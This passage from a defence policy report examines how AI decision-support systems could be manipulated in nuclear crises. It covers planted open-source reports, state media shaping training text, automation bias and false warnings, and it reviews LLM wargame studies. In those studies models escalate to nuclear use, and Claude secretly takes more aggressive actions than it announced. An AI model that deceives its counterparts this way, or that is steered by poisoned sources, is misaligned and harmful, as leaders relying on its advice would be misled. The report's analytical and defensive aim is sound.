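Modern decision-support systems take in much more than radar tracks and photographs. Probasco and colleagues found requests in the PLA notices of 2023 and 2024 for tools that would forecast unrest, political friction and natural disasters from news reports, social media posts and commercial data. One request was for "trend prediction for certain types of events", including the direction they would take. Another was for several models that would work together on video, images, speech and text from news and government sources. At least one was for a tool to help commanders plan their response to major events at home and abroad.

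The PLA sees AI systems that advise leaders partly as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. This is worrying because the officers who most need the help are probably the least able to notice the systems' mistakes.

Open sources also make it easy for an opponent to plant reports. Belmar can plant one in a system that collects news and social media just by publishing it somewhere the system monitors, whereas planting one with Arvenia's analysts requires a double agent whom they trust.

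The damage then depends on whether the software counts repeated reports as independent. Suppose Arvenia's system puts the chance of a northern landing at 20 per cent and raises the odds by half with each new report of one. One false rumour lifts the estimate to about 27 per cent (odds of 1.5 to 4). If ten accounts repeat the rumour and the system counts ten independent reports, the estimate rises to about 94 per cent (1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58, so odds of 58 to 4). Software can find copied text faster than any analyst, as Leonenko would have predicted, but AI can now write the same rumour in ten different ways.

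### Text that trains the adviser

A language model learns from public text, so it can absorb an opponent's material before anyone asks it a question. The best evidence comes from Hannah Waight and colleagues, who showed in *Nature* that state-controlled media shape the text available for training (cited in League and Dawson, 2026, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*). Models give answers friendlier to the government of a country with tight press control, such as Russia or China, when asked in that country's language.

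This does not show that anyone set out to influence the models, because a government that fills its own newspapers with praise will affect them as a by-product. The effect appears in answers to people who write in the country's language, so it may matter more for the government's own officials than for its enemies. League and Dawson add that Waight's team did not study strategic decisions.

Nuclear strategy may have a similar problem even without propaganda. Panda and Reddie (2026) point out in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, while officials express their doubts in private. A model trained on the public statements therefore learns from texts that states wrote to frighten each other. Panda and Reddie suggest that strategists write more about restraint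 and ending wars, partly because models will learn from it. Their proposal is benign and open, but a manipulator would use the same method of publishing text for models to learn from.

A system that searches the web when someone asks a question can pick up a page published that morning. Outsiders don't know how much such a page would sway a military system, because armed forces don't publish tests of their own tools.

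### Trusting the machine too much or too little

False output harms a leader only if someone acts on it. People tend to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it, which psychologists call automation bias. In studies of aviation, medicine and military operations, people accepted false alarms, overlooked anomalies and failed to check the advice against other sources. Even experts often gave up their own judgement when a system seemed highly confident.

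People with little exposure to AI tend to distrust it, while people with moderate experience often rely on it too much, so experience does not steadily make people better at judging when to trust it. Distrust can also slow decisions. In a wargame of a Taiwan crisis that the Carnegie Endowment hosted in 2024, leaders delayed decisions while they examined the reasoning behind the AI's recommendations.

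A manipulator can exploit either trust or distrust in an advisory system. If Arvenia's officers defer to their system, Belmar's false fleet goes straight into the minister's briefing. If they doubt it after discovering a few fakes, they will lose hours checking a genuine warning, which is close to what Chotikul called destructive reflexive control.

Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, also warn that current systems could flood leaders with information in a crisis. Komov listed overload among the techniques for attacking an enemy, but here the leaders' own software would cause it.

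### Twenty-one nuclear crises

If a model helps interpret an enemy, it matters how well it handles an opponent who bluffs. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

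On every turn, each model assessed the situation and the opponent's honesty, and then forecast the opponent's next move. It announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at once. Payne also built in accidents, which gave any action at the nuclear level a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming more extreme. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one.

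Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced in 72 to 75 per cent of cases, and Gemini in about half. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time, but 70 per cent of its actions were more aggressive than announced in the middle range, and 60 per cent at the highest levels. Claude behaved like the attacker in the north-or-south example who stays honest until a lie is worth telling. Its opponents had the record of its earlier moves but did not adjust to the pattern.

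It is unclear how much of this was deception. In one appendix, Payne describes announcements as the only way for the players to communicate within a turn. In another, he writes that players saw each other's announcements only after the turn ended. If the second description is right, a false announcement could not mislead the other player about the move it accompanied, and could only affect the sender's reputation.

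The models generally forecast their opponents' moves well. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts missed by 85 points on average, on a scale that went up to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The worst errors came when an opponent's behaviour changed. GPT-5.2 was cautious and lost every game without a deadline against the other models, but it won 75 per cent of games with one. Near the end of one game with a deadline, Gemini forecast a conventional attack because GPT-5.2 tended to threaten more than it did. GPT-5.2 chose an expanded nuclear campaign, which an accident turned into all-out war. GPT-5.2's announcement on that turn was accurate, so Gemini's mistake came from relying on its opponent's past behaviour.

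GPT-5.2 made a different error, attributing Claude's habit of going further than announced to poor self-control, although Claude described this habit as strategy in its private notes. In reflexive control terms, GPT-5.2 assumed that its opponent reasoned the same way it did.

Nuclear threats and strikes usually failed to make the other side back down. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions whose aftermath he could observe, and the opponent de-escalated after only 25 per cent of them. For the use of tactical nuclear weapons or worse, the figure was 18 per cent.

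No model ever chose any of the eight actions that ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. The mildest action any model chose was a return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7 per cent of choices. But the rules discouraged yielding. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game. The game included no citizens to mourn the dead, and a loser had nothing to gain by stopping early.

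### The game or the model?

League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, suspect that such rules explain much of the escalation. They simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states with AI players that set their own goals and could make any move, whereas Payne's players had to choose from a list. League and Dawson's players found ways out of the crisis without using nuclear weapons, even in a second version where one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only in a third version, in which that side had explicit orders to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they acknowledge they can't tell which difference from Payne's set-up mattered.

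*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, also describes simulations with milder results. Any nuclear use was usually limited, and most games ended in stalemates, pauses or bargaining. People escalate in games too. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), which compares models with people in geopolitical simulations, both groups chose harsher actions in the second round than in the first.

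The best evidence that the set-up matters comes from GPT-5.2, which three research teams tested in different ways.

| Test | Situation | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Long crisis against another model | 17 per cent of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | The same, with a known final turn | Every game |
| Touchent | Last move of a board game against an enemy that cannot retaliate | 93 to 100 per cent of runs |
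| Jensen and colleagues | One multiple-choice question about a crisis, with a real state as the decision-maker | Under 2 per cent of answers |

In the third test, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) told models to advise a nuclear-armed side that was expected to win, and left civilians and ethics out of the instructions. In the fourth, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. Every model nearly always avoided nuclear use, but the models recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent of answers about escalation. A single figure for how readily GPT-5.2 turns to nuclear weapons would therefore mean very little.

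### Fifty words of instruction

Small changes in wording can also greatly change a model's behavior. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) found that all five models tested in a wargame escalated in ways that were hard to predict. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) repeated part of that wargame, using one small model, Mistral-7B, to play eight countries over 14 simulated days.

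Lowering the "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's output is, from 1 to almost zero cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Adding an instruction of under 50 words to think privately about ways to de-escalate cut the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear actions. Adding a summary of research on escalation, also under 50 words, cut the score by only 8 per cent.

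Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature. But their result is also concerning, because if one instruction can make a model less aggressive, that suggests another could make it more aggressive. Jensen and colleagues tested this by adding sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. The share of nuclear threats and strikes rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM. It did not change significantly for the other five models.

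Language can also affect whether a model launches. In Touchent's scenario with two evenly matched sides, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. In a scenario its side was already winning, Touchent kept the prompt in English but told the model to reason in Japanese, and its launch rate fell from 93 to 37 per cent. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language, so a change of language that makes one model less likely to launch may have no effect on another.

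The country a model advises can affect its answers more than the framing does. Jensen and colleagues found that, averaged across models, 31 per cent of answers included nuclear threats or use when the model advised North Korea, compared with 10 per cent when it advised the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, since states have different doctrines.

The results of an informal test, *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), are harder to explain that way. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had to decide whether to destroy a missile battery, killing 1,000 enemy civilians to save 1,000 on its own side. Sonnet struck in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American and in 27 of 32 when they were Chinese. The pattern was weaker in Haiku 5.5, a smaller model in the same family, and absent in the larger Opus 5.5.

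Findings about one model therefore often fail to carry over to the next. The general tendency to escalate has been more persistent. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Xu and colleagues tested 12 more recent models in 2025 and got results similar to Rivera's. No one seems to have published a repeat of Payne's tournament with newer models, although he wrote that some follow-up work was under way.

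These quirks are weak links in a machine's filter that a manipulator could exploit, and they may be easier to find than a person's. An intelligence service can buy access to a commercial model and put the same crisis to it thousands of times, which it cannot do with a foreign minister. League and Dawson note that knowing which models an adversary uses could help in predicting its decisions. The service's predictions could still be wrong, because a ministry's version will have its own instructions, documents and tools, which Jensen and colleagues warn may change how a model behaves.

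### A player is not an adviser

In Payne's games the model played the leader, with no cabinet to consult, and its choice took effect at once. A model advising a real leader would offer options to someone who could ignore them, ask for others or call an ambassador. Panda and Reddie argue that games between models produce data about models and reveal little about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. Payne partly agrees. He writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions and that simulations need checking against known patterns of human reasoning.

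A model that advises a leader could be less dangerous than one that plays the leader in a war game, because a frightened human can refuse its advice. But an adviser could also do harm that games between models would not detect. It might leave out the option of waiting, or describe a threat so vividly that the leader overrates it, even if its final recommendation looks moderate.

These experiments also did not test the manipulation this report is concerned with, in which an enemy plants false reports in the material that an adviser summarises for a human leader. Payne's models misled each other about their intentions, and Jensen's team changed the question, but the facts of each scenario were true within the game.

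A more useful experiment would give experienced officials a crisis and an AI adviser, corrupt the adviser's sources for half of them, and compare the two groups' decisions. Some parts of this design have already been used. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes crisis wargames with players who had at least ten years of national security experience.

### Proposed safeguards

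Elbaum and Panter favour safeguards that a staff officer can apply without technical training, such as a low temperature setting and instructions to consider de-escalation. They also suggest supplying the model with expert documents and training it further on labelled examples. They tested only a small model with little safety training, which they chose as a hard case.

A low temperature makes a model's answers more consistent, which helps an opponent who is rehearsing against the same model. Consistent answers are not necessarily good. In the tests by Jensen and colleagues, Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

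Inconsistency is still a serious fault in an adviser. Each of the eight models answered the same escalation questions five times. A model gave the same answer all five times in only 43 per cent of cases, and mixed nuclear and non-nuclear answers in 24 per cent. Jensen and colleagues therefore recommend asking every question repeatedly, shuffling the order of the options, changing the country, and testing the exact system that officials will use. They do not say how much consistency is enough, and they have no human answers for comparison.

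Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that wargames using language models should be kept out of planning, doctrine and crisis response unless they have a safety case, a documented argument for their safety that others can audit. Matlin recommends using open-ended wargames to find the failures of AI advisers, but warns against treating good performance in one as proof of safety. Panda and Reddie would give models supporting roles, such as writing scenarios or helping human players think through an adversary's likely responses.

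These proposals mostly guard against a model's own tendencies. The American deception manual's routine for spotting enemy deception may be more useful against an enemy who feeds the model false material. A staff could ask whether the model's conclusion is one the enemy would want, trace it to its original sources, count ten copies of a rumour as one report, and check how far the conclusion depends on material that anyone could have published. These checks take time, so they are best done before a crisis.

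Probasco and colleagues want Washington and Beijing to discuss minimum technical standards for decision-support systems, though they think binding commitments are unlikely. A treaty would be hard to enforce partly because, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, nobody can yet verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. A rule about procedure would avoid that problem because neither government would have to inspect the other's model. For example, each side could promise that an officer will confirm any machine warning drawn from public sources before it reaches a leader. Each government would still have to trust the other's officers to follow the rule.

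## How could manipulation push a crisis toward war?

A manipulator usually wants a limited advantage, such as having a squadron of enemy warships in the wrong port. But a frightened government may react in ways the manipulator did not plan for, and between nuclear-armed states the result could be catastrophic. Suppose Arvenia and Belmar each have a few dozen nuclear missiles. Belmar staged its night of false air-raid alarms only to tire Arvenia's minister, but the alarms might convince her that Belmar was about to destroy Arvenia's missiles on the ground.

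SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, distinguishes inadvertent escalation from deliberate escalation, which a state intends, and accidental escalation, which results from mistaken or unauthorised acts. Manipulation blurs these categories. If the minister launches because she believes a false warning, she escalates deliberately, but the war is inadvertent from Belmar's side. If a colonel launches because of a forged order, the escalation is accidental.

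### False warning of attack

Suppose a warning system detects 90 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of days without an attack. How much a leader should believe a warning depends on how likely she thought an attack was before the warning. The table shows what would happen over 100,000 days.

| Chance of attack on a given day | Genuine warnings | False alarms | Chance that a warning is genuine |
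|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 999 | 8 per cent |
| 1 in 20 | 4,500 | 950 | 83 per cent |

Because the equipment is equally good in both rows, a manipulator can make a leader believe an attack is under way without touching her satellites or radar. If forged orders, planted rumours and faked videos raise her estimate of the chance of an attack from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20, the next ordinary false alarm will look real.

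A false alarm would still have to occur during the crisis. If the chance of one were 1 per cent a day, the chance of at least one in a thirteen-day crisis would be about 12 per cent (1 − 0.99¹³). Hardly any government would want to start a war this way, since its own cities would suffer the response. It is more likely to happen by mistake, for instance if a government exaggerates its readiness for war to win a concession and one of the other side's satellites then malfunctions.

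The best-known false alarm came on 26 September 1983, when relations between Moscow and Washington were very poor. A Soviet warning system indicated, at its highest level of confidence, that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026) reports that the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told army headquarters that the system had malfunctioned. He was right, because the satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds.

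Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, writes that Petrov doubted the warning because the system was new and relatively untested, and because the United States was unlikely to attack with only five missiles. Suppose that only one American attack in a hundred would begin with so few, while false alarms typically show a handful. A warning of five missiles would then be about as likely on a peaceful day (1 per cent) as on the day of an attack (0.9 per cent), so it should barely change anyone's mind.

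Nobody was trying to deceive Petrov, but his reasoning shows what a deceiver would have to overcome. He doubted the warning because it didn't match the attack he expected. An opponent who knew this and could tamper with the system would have shown him hundreds of missiles. Nazir and Imtiaz consider a Soviet strike almost certain if he had reported an attack, but this is hard to know, since his superiors could also have wondered why there were only five missiles.

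Detector Media's *Deepfakes and the Nuclear Threat* summarises an article by Erin Dumbacher in *Foreign Affairs*, which warns that automated warning systems and convincing fakes could together cause a fatal mistake. A faked video on social media could change what people watching a radar screen expect enough to move them from the first row of the table towards the second, even though it cannot put missiles on the screen.

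Something like this may have happened in the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. Nazir and Imtiaz write that, hours after Indian strikes on 10 May, people circulated fabricated satellite images of destroyed airfields and AI-generated audio in which a senior Pakistani commander seemed to declare a nuclear alert. They argue that such material doesn't need to be convincing, because uncertainty alone can make caution feel like weakness. But their source is an online commentary, and they cite no official in either country who heard the audio or acted on it. India and Pakistan also announced a ceasefire the same day. The episode shows that people will fabricate nuclear signals during a war, but it is very weak evidence that the fabrications brought the two countries closer to nuclear use.

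A later, better-documented case began on the evening of 1 November 2026, when hackers took over Air Alert, a Ukrainian app that warns people of incoming missiles and drones. In *Russian and Ukrainian hackers hijack emergency apps*, Antoniuk (2026) describes receiving several of the false warnings, which came in the app's familiar voice and mentioned radiation, chemical weapons and street fighting in Kyiv. One mentioned a possible strike by an Oreshnik, a Russian missile that can carry nuclear warheads. Hours later, hackers used a Russian emergency ministry app to announce that nuclear warheads were on their way to Russia.

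The Ukrainian air force soon denied the warnings and noted that they were in Russian, although official messages must be in Ukrainian. AsiaOne's *Hackers hit Ukraine and Russia's emergency apps, send fake nuclear alerts* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Kyiv residents who quickly guessed what had happened. The message in Russia was full of profanity and called the country's regions "swamps". Groups claimed responsibility for both attacks, but Reuters could not verify who was behind them.

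This is good evidence against the fear that any nuclear fake will cause panic, particularly since a local ceasefire had just expired and officials were warning of another large Russian strike. But the hackers were careless, and their targets were ordinary people who could look out of the window and check other channels. An officer with a few minutes to respond to a warning in the correct language would be in a harder position.

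The best protection is a second sensor that works differently, such as ground radar to check a satellite. If the second sensor has the same error rates, makes its mistakes independently and detects no missile, the 83 per cent in the table falls to about 32 per cent, and the 8 per cent to under 1. The sensors must be independent, though, because two programs that analyse the same satellite picture will probably both mistake the same cloud for a missile.

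### Less time to decide

Ionov listed cutting the enemy's time to decide among the methods of reflexive control. Rushing an opponent into errors makes sense in an ordinary battle, but between nuclear powers the error might be a nuclear launch.

Armed forces may also be shortening their own time to decide. SIPRI warns that AI could push leaders to react faster even if militaries use it only in conventional forces, and that opaque recommendations from decision-support systems can bias leaders towards acting. Nazir and Imtiaz contrast Petrov, who knew how his satellites could fail, with an official who sees a 94 per cent launch probability from a model whose reasoning nobody can reconstruct. The official has little basis for challenging that figure, and can't tell whether the model initially assumed a 1-in-1,000 or a 1-in-20 chance of attack.

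Human supervision may not help much if there is no time to check a system's output. Messmer notes that in 2003 American Patriot batteries, which defend against aircraft and missiles, shot down several friendly aircraft even though people supervised them. Operators of Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying targets, reportedly had too little time to verify its recommendations. Both cases involved conventional weapons, and no enemy was feeding either system false data.

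Manipulation is more dangerous when nuclear and conventional forces share equipment. SIPRI points out that American early-warning satellites detect both kinds of attack, and that Russia's Iskander launcher can fire missiles with either kind of warhead. Suppose Belmar jams an Arvenian satellite to hide its landing craft. If the satellite also watches for nuclear launches, the minister loses her warning of those too. She might reasonably think that Belmar is preparing a first strike and that she must use her missiles soon or lose them. The jamming could then start a nuclear crisis even if it hid the landing craft as planned.

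The time leaders have to decide also depends on geography. Missiles travel only a short distance between India and Pakistan, so SIPRI sees more pressure there to respond at once to a suspected attack. But a government may hesitate to use nuclear weapons so near its own people because of the fallout.

Messmer argues that AI could instead give leaders more time, since software can recognise an attack sooner than an analyst can. If missiles take 30 minutes to arrive and software cuts the analysis from ten minutes to two, there are eight more minutes for thought. Whether the leader gets those minutes depends on the procedure, because her generals might use them to prepare a launch or expect her decision eight minutes sooner. Messmer also concedes that there is little data from nuclear crises to train such software on, so it may be wrong about the next one.

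Nazir and Imtiaz favour "default-to-delay" systems, in which unusual inputs automatically slow the process down instead of speeding up the alert. This would make automatic the kind of delay that Petrov chose. However, an attacker who knew about the rule could send strange data to stall the defender just before a real attack. A government can therefore safely adopt the rule only if enough of its weapons would survive a first strike, for instance on submarines at sea. A government whose missiles are all in known silos would risk its whole arsenal with each delay, yet it needs the rule most because it feels the most pressure to launch quickly.

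### Doubting a genuine message

Crises often end because one side believes the other's promise to stop. If leaders expect fakes, they may disregard a sincere promise. In *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, Tucker (2026) reports a similar worry from an American special operations leader, and officials' view that the information environment is "much less transparent" than before. The worry is a forecast, though it comes from people with relevant experience.

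The evidence about publics is better. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) begins with the American strikes that hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab on 28 February 2026, and argues that generative AI lets every side in a war replace documented facts with permanent doubt. Such doubt could make a crisis harder to resolve, for example if one public refuses to believe that its forces killed children and so regards the other side's anger as a pretext.

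The Air Alert hack also deprived Ukrainians of some genuine information, because the developers suspended the service while officials were expecting a real strike. The service had 6.6 million active users at the start of the year, but sirens and Kyiv's own app kept working, so the loss was small. A hacker who wanted to silence warnings might find it easier to discredit them than to block them, since the owners will then switch the system off themselves.

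Fear of cloned voices may harm leaders less than the public, because a verbal promise was never strong evidence in a crisis. Suppose Belmar gathers troops for what it calls an exercise, and Arvenia's minister thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that it is cover for an attack. Belmar's president phones to say that it is only an exercise. A peaceful president would make this call nine times in ten, and an attacker perhaps six times in ten, because Komov's "pacification" requires it. The call should lower her estimate only to about 22 per cent (0.18 ÷ 0.81). If fear of cloned voices makes her ignore it, her estimate stays at 30 per cent.

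Belmar could reassure her much better by moving its landing craft out of range. Perhaps six peaceful presidents in ten would move them, but only one attacker in twenty, because moving them would ruin the attack. Her estimate of the chance of an attack would fall to about 3 per cent (0.015 ÷ 0.435). She can also check the move with her own satellites, while a country without any would have to trust an ally's pictures or buy images from a company.

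Governments still need words to explain what the other side cannot see. If an Arvenian missile flies into Belmar because of a technical fault, only Arvenia knows that it was a fault, and it must explain this within minutes to people who are already frightened. A hotline is most valuable in such a case. Nazir and Imtiaz complain that India and Pakistan have no crisis hotline "worthy of the name". That seems too harsh, since the two armies' heads of operations agreed the May 2025 ceasefire by telephone.

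A hotline also needs authentication, a way to confirm who is speaking. Governments can exchange codes in advance, or sign messages cryptographically so that no one without the secret key can forge the signature. Neither method shows whether the message is true. Belmar's real president can lie on a secure line, and a leader may trust him too much because the line is secure.

### Trusting a model of the enemy

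Manipulation can push a crisis toward war through the manipulator's mistakes as well as the target's. The manipulator may overestimate how precisely he can steer the other side.

Beauchamp-Mustafaga describes a hypothetical crisis in which Beijing relies on cognitive modelling to predict Washington's decisions. He thinks it highly improbable that China could outguess the United States throughout a crisis, but much more likely, though far from certain, that the PLA would convince itself that it could. Beijing might then push Washington to its predicted limit, expecting the Americans to back down. In his example, the PLA tells the leadership that the United States will give way if China suddenly hits an aircraft carrier with a missile or cripples it with a cyberattack. Instead, Washington sends two more carrier groups, which Beijing has not planned for.

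This scenario is based on a handful of Chinese texts. A 2016 article claimed that data collected in peacetime would let the PLA "accurately predict" the enemy government's and public's attitudes to a war. In 2017, researchers at the PLA's National Defense University used deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, to model decisions about deterrence, with a database of 20 possible actions. Other PLA researchers admitted they could not yet produce credible results. Beauchamp-Mustafaga could not tell whether the enthusiasts were mainstream or outsiders competing for money, and he saw few if any concrete signs of a dramatic change in Chinese behaviour.

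Since he finished his research in 2021, language models have made it easy to build a program that answers questions in the manner of a particular foreign leader. The answers may be no more accurate than a psychological profile, but they are fluent and available at any hour, which could make misplaced confidence more likely.

A steering plan usually needs several predictions to come true in sequence. If a model is right 90 per cent of the time, the chance that five independent predictions are all right is about 59 per cent (0.9⁵). If Beijing would lose nine times as much from a war as it would gain from an American retreat, the gamble is worth taking only when the chance of a retreat exceeds 90 per cent. A planner who mistook the model's accuracy on one step for its accuracy on the whole sequence would think the gamble broke even, when its chance of success was only about 59 per cent.

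A correct prediction in an easy case could make this worse. Beauchamp-Mustafaga suggests that Beijing might test its predictions by seizing the Pratas Islands, a small group that Taiwan controls. If Washington did nothing, the modellers would claim success. But Washington might have done nothing whatever the model predicted, and the test would reveal little about how it would respond to an invasion of Taiwan itself.

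Peacetime influence operations could also mislead the government that runs them. In another of his examples, the PLA believes it has made American officials doubt that Japan would let them use its bases. Beijing might then threaten or strike Japan early in a crisis, expecting the Americans to withdraw. That belief would rest on the PLA's own reports of success, the same problem Wadenstrom found in the Russian security service before the invasion of Ukraine.

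Overconfidence of this kind can arise without AI and outside China. Beauchamp-Mustafaga compares the Chinese hopes with American enthusiasm in the early 2000s for using superior information to overcome the "fog of war", and Calabria (2026), in *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit*, warns of a general crisis of overconfidence as AI enters nuclear affairs. A model could even prevent a war if it predicted that the Americans would fight and Beijing believed it, but such software is most dangerous when leaders accept only the predictions they like.

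A leadership could protect itself by having its modellers write down predictions of ordinary foreign decisions, such as votes and troop movements, and counting how many came true. The rival government has a harder choice, because an American president who behaves unpredictably can make Chinese models useless but would also leave Beijing without a plan in the middle of a crisis. Beauchamp-Mustafaga sees an opportunity for the United States to surprise Chinese planners. It is probably safer for Washington to be unpredictable about where its ships are but quite predictable about whether it would respond to an attack on one.

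### Seeing tricks everywhere

Governments that study manipulation closely may start to see it where there is none. PLA analysts did this when they concluded that early American forecasts of a quick Russian victory in Ukraine were a deliberate "cognitive smoke bomb". Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga report that these analysts see the forecasts, American declassification of intelligence and cyber support for Ukraine as parts of one coordinated effort.

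Washington moved its embassy out of Kyiv before the invasion, as a government that believed its forecast would, and this counts against the theory. The Kremlin was also already planning a quick victory and hardly needed American encouragement.

In a crisis over Taiwan, the same habit could be dangerous. A suspicious analyst in Beijing could dismiss an American statement that a Chinese landing would fail as a bluff, and a statement that it would succeed as a trap. He would then learn nothing from what Washington said, and a sincere reassurance might even alarm him, just as the defender in the north-or-south example prepares for the opposite of what he sees. Accidents cause similar trouble. In Payne's simulation, only the side that had an accident knew it was one, and a suspicious opponent would assume it was deliberate. According to Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Beijing publicly assesses that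 it is behind the United States in strategic messaging and disinformation. Analysts who believe this have another reason to suspect American deception.

There is no sign yet that the smoke-bomb theory has influenced a Chinese decision, and officers may repeat it partly because it supports bigger budgets for their own messaging. Suspicion can also be useful, as when Petrov and the residents of Kyiv rightly doubted the warnings they received. Doubting a warning tends to calm a crisis. But a government that becomes equally suspicious of all foreign messages will also doubt reassurances, which tends to inflame a crisis.

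When American intelligence staffs look for deception, they routinely ask what the enemy might want them to do. Almost any event can be given some answer, so the question can make them too suspicious. To guard against this, staffs should also ask whether the other side acted as though it believed its own words, and whether an ordinary error would explain the event equally well.

### Bluffs that keep the peace

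Deception can also prevent a war. If Arvenia has ten missiles and displays forty convincing dummies, Belmar may decide not to land. Komov's list of techniques includes "deterrence" for this reason, and a 2021 RAND report predicted that deepfakes would help the PLA use disinformation for deterrence.

Whether a bluff pushes a crisis toward war depends largely on what it is about. If a state pretends to have more hidden missiles than it really has, a first strike against it looks pointless and its enemy can safely wait, which improves crisis stability as long as the enemy believes the bluff. Pretending to be able to destroy the enemy's missiles on the ground reduces stability even if the enemy believes it, because waiting then looks dangerous and the enemy may launch at the first suspicious signal.

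Bluffs can also fail. The 2001 edition of the PLA's *Science of Military Strategy* warned that deterrence does not work if the other side never receives the signal, finds it unclear or takes it for a bluff. When an enemy calls a bluff, the bluffer has to back down or fight without the weapons it pretended to have.

Leaders' skepticism about dubious reports can help prevent war, but only up to a point. The known false alarms and fakes mostly had obvious flaws, such as showing only five missiles or using the wrong language. People who learn to discount warnings will also discount some real ones. In the table above, a leader who ignored every warning would avoid all 950 false alarms but would be taken by surprise 4,500 times.

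### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the need "to maintain human control" over any decision to use nuclear weapons (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). He also said that Biden had stressed keeping the two militaries in contact to avoid mistakes and miscalculation. By June 2025, according to SIPRI, just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states had explicitly said they would keep humans in control.

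Messmer describes the Lima statement as an agreement to keep AI out of launch decisions, but the text doesn't go that far. A president who launches on an AI system's advice still controls the decision. Nazir and Imtiaz similarly note that the pledge leaves out the systems that shape what leaders know in the minutes before that decision. This gap is serious because every doctrine of manipulation targets human decision-makers, and a pledge that stops a machine from launching by itself would not keep a minister from believing a forged order.

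The statement appears in an account of a meeting, with no treaty behind it and no way to verify it. President Trump has since discussed a broader version with Xi that covers conventional as well as nuclear weapons. After the two leaders met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how this would work. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", because a tired officer who approves a target every few seconds is still involved.

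The most useful step may be an earlier one, the agreement between the United States and China at their September 2026 summit in Washington to set up a channel for incidents involving AI. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), which described the Chinese statement as "light on details". The two governments use different terms for the subject. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House on a channel for "SI incidents", short for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese State Council called them "AI incidents".

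It is also unclear what would count as an incident. If someone used a cloned voice of a Chinese general to order ships to sea, or an American warning system misidentified a cloud as a missile, officers on both sides would need to know whether to use this channel or the military one, and who would answer. They would also need an authentication code agreed on before the crisis, because the first message after a forged order will look like another forgery.

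## Could a state manipulate a rival's view of the AI race?

A government that misjudges how far ahead its rival is in AI may waste money, give up or attack. Some Russian writers think the United States exploited this kind of misjudgement in the 1980s with the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on how to shoot down Soviet missiles, partly with lasers and other weapons in space. President Ronald Reagan announced the programme, which became known as Star Wars, in March 1983.

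### Did Star Wars exhaust the Soviet economy?

In the Russian account Thomas reports, Washington boasted of its progress on SDI, Moscow tried to keep pace, and the cost exhausted the Soviet economy. Major General N. I. Turko, an instructor at the General Staff Academy, believed that American information weapons did more to defeat the Soviet Union than any other kind of weapon, and SDI is the obvious example. By 2004, some Russians also wondered whether "information warfare" was the same trick, to lure Russia into spending vast sums on technology beyond its reach.

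For years it was hard to check how the Soviet Union had responded to Star Wars, the US missile defence programme. Soviet memoirs were ambiguous, and almost nobody had a good picture of the Soviet side until researchers reached the archives (Podvig 2013). *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* reconstructs the Soviet response from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry.

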